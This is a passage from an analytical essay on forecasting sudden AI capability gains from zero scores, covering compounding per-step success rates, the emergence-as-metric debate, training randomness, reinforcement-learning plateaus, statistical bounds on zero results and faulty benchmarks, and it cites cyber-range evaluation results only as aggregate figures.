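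A forecaster in February 2026 who had only the averages on the company network could draw a straight line through 1.7 and 9.8, which rises by 0.45 steps a month and reaches 32 in early 2030. If the average instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it reaches 32 in about February 2027. Both methods estimate when the average run will finish, but the first finished run should come well before that.

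Under the pⁿ formula, an average of 9.8 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 91% per step, which implies that 5% of runs should finish. Ten runs would have about a 40% chance of including a finished one. On the larger budget, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that 22% of runs should finish. None of its ten did, which would happen about 9% of the time if the formula were right. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies 46%, and three of its ten runs finished. The formula seems somewhat too optimistic, as one would expect if runs tend to stall at the same few hard steps, but it would have been a much better guide than the straight line. A forecaster using it would have seen that a finished run could come with the next model or two, but could not have predicted the month, which depended on when a developer would release a better model.

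This test favors the formula because we already know the answer. In February, nobody could have checked whether the later steps were about as hard as the earlier ones. The formula also doesn't account for real runs in these simulations, which may end because the tokens run out.

On the industrial network, step counts were a much weaker sign of coming success. The best average was 1.4 of 7 steps, and no run had got past the third. The formula converts that average into a 59% chance of completing each step and a 2.5% chance of finishing, but with so few steps completed, these figures are little more than a guess about the last four. Mythos Preview also failed there in April. AISI said it got stuck in sections with ordinary computer systems, so its failure did not necessarily show weakness at the industrial part. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported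 that the later version finished three runs in ten.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* identifies the simulation this version finished as the 7-step one. The first completions on the two networks came about a month apart, although the average had been climbing visibly for eighteen months on one network and had barely passed one step on the other. The second completion did not require a new model release, so a forecaster who watched only for new products would have missed a reason to update.

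The number of steps was also a poor guide to which network was harder. The later version of Mythos Preview finished 60% of its runs on the 32-step network and 30% on the 7-step industrial one. Under the formula, those rates imply about 98% success per step on the first and 84% on the second. Ten runs are too few for precise estimates, but the industrial steps were clearly harder.

Even on the same network, two models that make the same early progress can stop at different steps. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the company network and then stalled. AISI notes that the step counts can't show whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A model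 that lacks one skill might complete the rest of the chain once it gains that skill, while a model that can't sustain a long plan would probably stall again a few steps later.

### The argument that sudden rises come from the metric

By 2022, researchers had collected many tasks on which small language models scored at the floor and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called this emergence, meaning that the smaller models' scores on a task gave no sign of the coming rise. The BIG-bench team had already noticed that some of the jumps disappeared under scoring that gave partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this observation into a general argument and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

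They begin with a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they assume that

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. If the scoring rule demands an exact match on an answer of L tokens, then

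accuracy ≈ exp(−loss)ᴸ

This is the same pⁿ formula, with each token as a step. If the scoring rule instead counts incorrect tokens, the expected count is about L(1 − exp(−loss)), which falls in proportion to the per-token error rate.

For a five-token answer, as the success rate per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Both metrics describe the same models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but they find that the resulting curves look like the published cases of emergence.

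They tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using GPT-3 and its close relatives, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to get the right answer), the improvement was much more gradual. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match, because the earlier tests had been too small to detect their low success rate. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

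For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-bench used 39 preferred metrics, and at most 5 of them showed signs of emergence on any task. In a hand-annotated list, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. Multiple-choice grading gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model gets nothing if it gives the correct one 49% and full credit if it gives it 51%, so steady improvement can appear as a jump even when the task doesn't require a chain of steps. For Google's LaMDA models, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the assigned probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps they had selected disappeared.

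The 92% figure is limited evidence because it is a share of the claimed cases, and most BIG-bench tasks may well use those two metrics anyway. The LaMDA comparison is stronger evidence because it changes the scoring while keeping the same tasks and models. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, for example by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the famous ones.

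Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that edit distance is a strange way to grade arithmetic. If the right sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, the answer is off by 7,000 but may need only one token changed. They also point out that the results from the larger test set are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which obscures a jump that still appears on an ordinary one. On the logarithmic axis, a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than one from 0.1% to 1%.

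The second objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero and rose with size. Someone who knew this would have had a trend to forecast from, even if its last part was steep. The first objection is harder to answer because it concerns whether a smooth measure tracks what people want to know.

### When only the whole result counts

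A bank transfer does not arrive if one digit of the account number is wrong. Much of what people want from AI systems, and some of what they fear, likewise depends on getting every step right. If a system goes from finishing such a task 0.1% of the time to 60% of the time within a year, it has become useful or dangerous in that year, even if its accuracy on each step improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric may depend on human preferences and that language models may still have emergent abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some thresholds remain when the metric is changed.

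All-or-nothing scoring can also be the wrong choice. An intruder who completes 22 of 32 steps inside a company's network may already have done serious damage, even though the count of finished attacks is still zero. On the 20-job chains in APIFlow-Bench, 77% of the failed runs left the web service in the correct final state, but the model then reported a wrong or incomplete answer. Those runs would be good enough for someone who only wanted the records updated, but not for someone whose software was waiting for the answer.

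Forecasters who care about the whole result can still forecast the smooth measure and convert it, but most of the difficulty is in the conversion. For example, a forecast of 93% success per step on a 32-step task, give or take three points, would be impressively precise, yet it converts to anything from 3% to 27% success on the whole task. If the steps are not independent, the range is even wider.

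*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that partial-credit scores did not reliably predict accuracy on word unscrambling, one of the tasks in this debate. Edit distance improved at first as models grew, then levelled off, and it was only weakly related to how often they found the right word. A substitute score that gave credit for similar meaning and matching letters did no better. The paper argues that even a perfect forecast of that score would not reliably predict the number of correct answers, because the relationship between the two is too noisy.

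Measured results on whole tasks can improve the conversion. In APIFlow-Bench, chains of 20 jobs had the pass rate that the formula predicts for chains of about seven, so a forecaster could use seven in the formula for the next model. But Wan and colleagues could calculate that figure only because models were already completing the chains. While every run still fails, a forecaster has to guess how many steps to use.

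## Can an ability itself appear suddenly?

The scoring rule can explain a sudden rise in a score only if some underlying quantity, such as the success rate per step, improves gradually. If that quantity also jumps, finer scoring won't reveal a gradual trend. Most of the evidence for such jumps comes from small models, which researchers can train many times. It covers both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

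### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergence by model size. But a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and gave every copy twelve tests.

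On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. In symbols, with L for the loss and η for the threshold:

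score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. This describes a sudden start to a gradual climb, not a leap from nothing to mastery.

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule had created the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this probably wasn't the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Until the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75, which a model can get without reading the question by giving each of four options 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). The models had probably become less confident in wrong answers, not better at finding right ones. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also observed a threshold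 under a continuous probability metric, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

This is good evidence that continuous scoring doesn't remove every threshold, but the check covered only multiple-choice tests. GSM8K requires an exact final answer after several steps of reasoning, so the pⁿ effect could still explain its threshold. On MMLU, the models may have been learning to handle the multiple-choice format rather than the subjects, but Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They think MMLU's threshold comes from the difficulty of its questions, but they did not test this directly.

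A forecaster who knew the threshold in advance could calculate the model size at which loss would cross it, because loss falls predictably as models grow. But the researchers learned the value of 2.2 only from models that had already crossed it. The value also applies only to their own text and tokenizer, so forecasters can't compare another developer's loss with it.

### Training the same model again

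A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting weights. Developers normally train a large model once, so nobody sees what a different seed would have produced. Researchers have trained small models repeatedly with different seeds, and the results differ more than a smooth scaling curve would suggest.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The tasks included finishing a repeated string of characters, continuing a numbered list, completing a word that had appeared earlier, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. They counted an ability as present once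 the model gave the correct next token its highest probability.

On the repeated string, some of the smaller models never learned the task, while others of the same size learned it at widely different points in training. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average. So size affected how likely a model was to learn the task and when it typically did, but did not determine exactly when the ability appeared.

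The probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies, which for most of training are 1,000 steps apart, so counting only the top-ranked token doesn't explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Around the jump, several of the model's attention units went from spreading attention roughly equally across tokens to focusing it on the relevant ones. For the repeated string, one unit learned to find the previous token and another to find the token to copy.

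They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 units from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model evidently already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right attention patterns, but an outside tester would have seen almost no sign of this in its answers.

The same team also used artificial tasks, where the correct attention pattern is known and they could control how hard learning was. In one task, models predicted a row of coloured cells, each determined by three neighbouring cells in the row before. With short rows, models learned this smoothly. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no more complicated. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps. A model that made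 no progress in 10,000 steps could therefore still have been able to learn the task with a little guidance.

These results come from small models on elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. They mostly tracked one example per task, because different examples of the same task jumped at slightly different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of varied questions would average over many such jumps, so it could rise quite smoothly. Sudden learning is therefore most likely to show in a score when one missing skill blocks nearly every question.

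### Two clusters

To see the whole spread of outcomes, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size. In one experiment, they taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds per size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer sums and the others mostly unable to. A plot with one model per size can show a large jump when the next model happens to fall in the higher-scoring cluster. With other seeds, the same experiment shows a fairly straight line.

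The share of successful runs, meaning those above 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped because, at some size, the high-accuracy cluster of runs became larger than the low-accuracy one. The only real break in the success rate came at three layers, where successes on the longer sums appeared abruptly. No model with fewer layers could do those sums. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher training one model per size would probably have put the minimum size too high.

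To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in the answer, and found that the clusters remained.

They found something similar with MMLU. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset some of its final parts, and continued its training 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near 0%, below the 25% expected by chance, because the models didn't answer in the required form. At 10%, the runs split between near 0% and at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times the size consistently scored around chance or better with the 10% mixture. Much of this "emergence" is therefore the ability to answer a multiple-choice question at all. This supports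 the format explanation of MMLU's threshold, at least for models reset and retrained this way.

In a grammar experiment, adding layers to a model made its test result worse for some random seeds. The models were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70%, apparently without following either rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

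These results qualify the finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Across the 80 seeds, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while results on MMLU formed several. Loss may predict the average score well without showing which of two nearly identical runs has acquired a particular skill.

### Reinforcement learning when every attempt fails

The models that score highest on hard benchmarks also go through reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can check. A common method is group-relative training, known as GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say 16, and each gets a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

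advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625. The success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

If all 16 attempts fail, the average is zero and so is every difference from it. (Programmers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) No attempt becomes more or less likely, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

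Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way around this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen any in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0% on this family at pass@128, meaning that it produced no complete solution in 128 attempts at each puzzle.

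Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards made no progress, as the formula predicts. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of its test cases that it passed. This gave the attempts in a group different rewards, so the model could learn from them. Progress still levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, starting from the model this warm-up had produced. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved all the held-out puzzles at pass@128.

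Sun and colleagues call this rise grokking. The term originally referred to a network memorizing its training examples and then, much later, suddenly succeeding on new ones. Here, success came late on the training problems themselves.

Some of the plateau may have been steady growth at rates too low to see, though the published chart doesn't show how much. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a full-pass rate of 0.01%, the model succeeds about once every 13 steps. At 1%, it succeeds about eight times per step. More successes give the model more to learn from, which leads to still more successes. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.01% to 1% is as large a gain as going from 1% to 50%.

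The 450-step plateau also lasted less than a day and a half, since a run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors. People outside the company that trains such a model would see one release that scores zero and a later one that doesn't.

A different model with 14 billion parameters showed a similar plateau and rise on HAS, and so did the 4-billion-parameter model when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. But the timing depended heavily on the method. Reusing earlier successes made the rise come earlier but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the rise come earlier, but made training less stable. On another family of puzzles, continued training after the rise caused performance to collapse again. The researchers list a single random seed in their settings, so another run with the same method might have had a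 noticeably longer or shorter plateau.

Warm-up didn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

### Why a plateau can end in rapid mastery

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that plateaus of this kind must occur in a simplified setting. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of the final answer. In the task, the model must apply L operations in the right order to reach a final state. It can already do each operation and has to learn which one comes next, but it gets a reward only for reaching the final state.

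Let Δ be the margin by which the model favours the right next step over an unrelated wrong one. Once guessing is set aside, the chance of success is roughly Δᴸ, which is the pⁿ formula again. The strength of the learning signal also contains it:

signal ∝ Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

With Δ at 0.5, the signal is about 0.016 from a 5-step problem and about 10⁻¹⁴ from a 45-step problem. The multiplication that keeps a score at zero therefore also prevents the model from learning to raise it.

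Training usually mixes easy and hard problems, and the theorem describes how a model progresses from one problem length to the next in such a mixture. If each length is many times the one before, a model that succeeds 99% of the time on one length stays below 1% on the next for a long time, then rises from 1% to 99% comparatively quickly. The wait is much shorter if each length is only a few times the one before, because the model starts to succeed on the longer problems while it is still learning from the shorter ones.

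The model keeps improving during the long wait, but neither its score on the short problems nor its score on the long ones shows this. Longer problems spread the model's attention over more operations, so they require that attention to be more precise. Training on the short problems continues to make it more precise, but only slowly, because the factor 1 − Δ is tiny when a model rarely makes mistakes.

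The proof covers a network with one attention layer and problems that differ only in length. To see whether real models behave similarly, Huang and colleagues trained two models on multiplication with all-or-nothing rewards. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at 0% for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, learned from six-digit numbers alone and could then multiply some longer numbers.

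Mixing the lengths helped when the gaps between them were small. When the mixture included every length from three to nine digits, scores began to rise on one length after another. When the gaps were large, the score on the next length rose only after a long plateau, and the score on the hardest length stayed at zero. The researchers count these results as support for the theorem, which does predict both the successive rises and the delay. But a score that is still zero after 1,000 steps is equally consistent with a long plateau and a permanent failure.

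### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers disagree about what happened in cases like HAS. As Sun and colleagues describe the dispute, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models did as well or better when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that the original model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve. Wu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for the same limit.

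On the other side, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that prolonged training extended what models could do, especially on puzzles where the original model did poorly. The HAS result is clearer evidence, because the puzzle language was new and the original model had no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that partly reconciles the two sides. It found real gains mainly when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. If that is right, studies using problems the model can already solve, or problems far beyond its ability, will tend to find no new abilities.

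Even the HAS result doesn't rule out the sceptical view. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 held-out puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. That is strong evidence that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a trillion. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so a sceptic can always say that the model could already produce the solution, however rarely. Without a stated budget, the claim that training only makes rare successes common is almost impossible to refute.

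A fair test would give the original model as many attempts as the training used. For HAS, that is about 420,000 over the warm-up and the plateau. If the original model solves some fresh puzzles within this budget, training may have only found rare successes and repeated them. If it solves none, researchers could calculate the probability it gives to the trained model's correct solutions. If those probabilities are so small that even billions of attempts would almost certainly fail, and the trained model reliably solves new puzzles, then training has created the ability for practical purposes. The calculation would need to include many different correct solutions, since the original model might be more likely to write the same program in another way.

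From the evidence so far, I think training can build new procedures out of skills a model already has. The theorem assumes this, and the bouncing-ball experiments fit it. After training on simulations that each had one complication, such as a moving container or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of some tasks that combined two complications, compared with almost none before. But it stayed near zero on tasks that required a different kind of solution, such as finding conditions under which the motion repeats exactly.

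The dispute matters for forecasting because, if the sceptics are right, giving today's model many attempts at a task would show the limit of what reinforcement learning could train it to do. HAS shows that 128 attempts are too few to establish that limit. PREPEND shows that a score can also stay at zero after reinforcement learning.

### What this means for dating a rise

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how likely a training run is to produce some ability in each generation of models, and can detect the ability perfectly. In the hypothetical example below, the chances are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% over four generations. The last two columns show the chance that the first success comes in each generation, for one developer with one run per generation and for five developers with independent runs.

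| Generation | Odds for a single run | First success, one developer | First success, any of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 49% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 23% | under 1% |

For the single developer, the best guess is that the ability appears in the third generation, but that guess is wrong more than half the time. About 3% of the time, the ability hasn't appeared even after the fourth. Better scoring would not narrow this spread, because the uncertainty is about a training run that hasn't happened yet. With five developers, the first success probably comes one or two generations earlier, and the range is narrower. A forecast about "any AI system" therefore needs a different distribution from a forecast about one company's next model. Real developers use similar data and methods, so their runs are not independent, and the true figures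 for five would lie between the two columns.

Nobody knows how much of this luck remains at the largest sizes, because nobody trains the largest models dozens of times. In the small-model experiments, the odds of success generally improved with size, so an ability that appears by chance in small models may be almost certain to appear in large ones. The abilities now at zero are harder, though, so chance may still affect whether today's largest models acquire them. Chance also matters less when training runs are short, because a developer whose three-day run fails can change the seed and try again. That is hardly practical for a pretraining run that takes months.

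Training choices can matter as much as luck, and outsiders rarely see them. Sun and colleagues also tried to get the model to solve HAS without partial credit, by training it on other puzzles first. After the same basic puzzles, one version practised recognizing colour patterns and another practised treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers. The two sets were about equally hard, but the pattern version went on to solve nearly all of HAS, while the other stayed at a low pass rate. A forecaster who had measured the original model perfectly would still have needed to know which puzzles the developer would choose.

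## How can a measurement floor be told from a true absence?

The score on the PREPEND puzzles stayed at zero through a whole training run, but that result alone can't show whether a longer run would have worked. A forecaster can calculate how high the true success rate could still be, given a score of zero. Further tests are needed to find out why the attempts failed, because a broken answer key and a missing skill both produce that score.

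### What a row of failures rules out

If a system succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system with a higher success rate would fail every attempt in fewer than one test in twenty. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, 50 failures with up to 5.8%, and 300 failures with up to 1.0%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n once n is above 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in a 1983 paper on medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations in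 which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the report.

The best estimate may be far below the upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three (3/n) puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Starting from a prior (a distribution of belief before seeing the data) centred on that figure, Winkler and colleagues estimate the risk at 0.02%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.11%. For an AI system, the prior can draw on how earlier models did and how this one does on similar tasks. A forecaster who ignores this evidence and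 uses 3/n as the current success rate will tend to expect success too soon.

After ten failures, the priors that statisticians commonly treat as uninformative put the 95% upper bound on the success rate anywhere from almost zero to 24%. With so few attempts, the conclusion comes mostly from the prior, even when the prior looks neutral.

How the attempts are spread across tasks also matters. If a system fails 100 attempts at one task, its success rate on that task is probably below 3%, but the result is no direct evidence about other tasks. If it fails one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the 3% limit applies to its average success rate across them. The system could still be able to solve three of the tasks about 63% of the time each, since it would then fail all three in about one run in twenty. A zero from a single run of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the system can't do a given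 task in it.

Repeated attempts usually share a prompt, a set of tools and a grader. If the grader rejects the right answer, 100 failures repeat the same mistake. The formula gives an upper limit on the success rate under the test's conditions, and the rate may be different under others.

### Zeros along a chain

For a long task, testers can start the system from a prepared state at each milestone instead of waiting for it to get there on its own. Suppose it fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the upper bound on the success rate at each milestone is 31%, and multiplying the four bounds gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the chance of passing them all in a row. This is far too high because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. If all four rates were 31%, forty failures in forty attempts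 would occur less than once in two million repeats of the test. Calculating one bound from all forty failures together lowers it to about 0.006%.

That is the limit for one uninterrupted run, but an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how many failures at each milestone would certify that the whole chain is still unlikely. The answer depends heavily on what a mistake costs the agent. With k milestones, a small success rate p at each, and B attempts in total (each attempt being one try at one milestone), the chance of finishing is roughly

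B·pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed

They apply this to a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, these results imply, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

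Their formula can also be used to plan a test. If mistakes erase all progress, nine failures at each of four milestones are enough to certify the same 1% limit for an agent that gets 100 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the number rises to 130. For 1,000 attempts, the figures are 16 and about 1,300. Many real agents can save their work, so the larger numbers often apply, and few published tests come close to them.

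Even a record that large depends on two assumptions that the test doesn't check. One is that the agent does no better in states it reaches by itself than in the prepared ones. The other is that passing one milestone and passing another don't share a hidden cause. Suppose 5% of runs begin with the right approach and pass both milestones of a task, while the rest pass neither. A tester who multiplies the two 5% pass rates will expect 0.25% of runs to complete the task, but 5% do. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who reported that estimates based on milestones can understate how often a system completes the whole task.

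### Attempts, budgets and prompts

In the simulated attack on a company network, Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs on the larger token budget, and Mythos Preview finished three of ten. If both models had a 15% success rate, each would have a 20% chance of finishing none of ten runs and an 18% chance of finishing at least three. So the finished runs alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better, though the step counts also suggested it was. Running more attempts can test whether a zero has this cause, and the bound gives the number needed.

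A system can also fail because it runs out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models much larger budgets than published tests normally allow, and repeated chances to submit an answer. Average scores on FrontierMath rose by 11.7 percentage points when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, though this figure comes from only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and a budget more than 600 times larger added the same amount on the medical questions of HealthBench. The gains varied widely between models.

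The way failed runs end often indicates whether a larger token budget is worth trying. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro only 1% did, and in the rest the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. A budget can also become too small as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens earlier, while later ones mostly kept improving. A new model that scores zero at last year's budget may therefore have more unmeasured ability than an older model with the same score.

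The best-known case of weak elicitation involves BIG-bench. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) took 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. When prompted to write out their reasoning before answering, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. On several tasks where accuracy had stayed flat as models grew, it now rose with model size. Developers have since trained their models to reason this way without being asked, so the same prompt is unlikely to raise a score of zero today. It is still worth trying several prompts and harnesses, and perhaps a little training on similar tasks, before concluding that a system lacks the ability.

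Some zeros come from attempts that never produced an answer the grader could mark. FrontierMath requires the answer as a short program submitted through a particular tool, and gives no credit if none arrives. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 problems when it tested Grok 4 in July 2025, and most such problems were counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%, and would have scored zero if the connection had failed on that problem too. Refusals have the same effect, and safety filters caused them in some fields of GDPx. Testers can detect both kinds of failure by reading the transcripts and by including a few easy problems in the same format, which the model should solve if the set-up works.

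### Faulty tasks

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the full collection, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

In January, Epoch AI had found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem. Regrading the old answers showed that five versions of OpenAI's models had answered correctly. Another problem was misstated, and Epoch AI reran it only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This saved money, but the lowest-scoring models, whose zeros were most in doubt, did not get a second try.

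Coding tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

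OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark. As models solve the sound problems, faulty ones make up more of what is left. On a benchmark where every system scores zero, systems fail the sound tasks too, so their failures can't be used to identify the faulty ones. A better check is to have an expert solve the task using only what the system receives, and then submit the solution to the same grader. ARC-AGI-3's designers did roughly this by testing each game on people. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 of 500 problems that Epoch has validated on its own computers.

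A rise from zero on a faulty task can be worse evidence of ability than the zero was. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so it probably succeeded because it had seen the answer. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and in some of those an incomplete fix can pass.

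### Missing information, tools and skills

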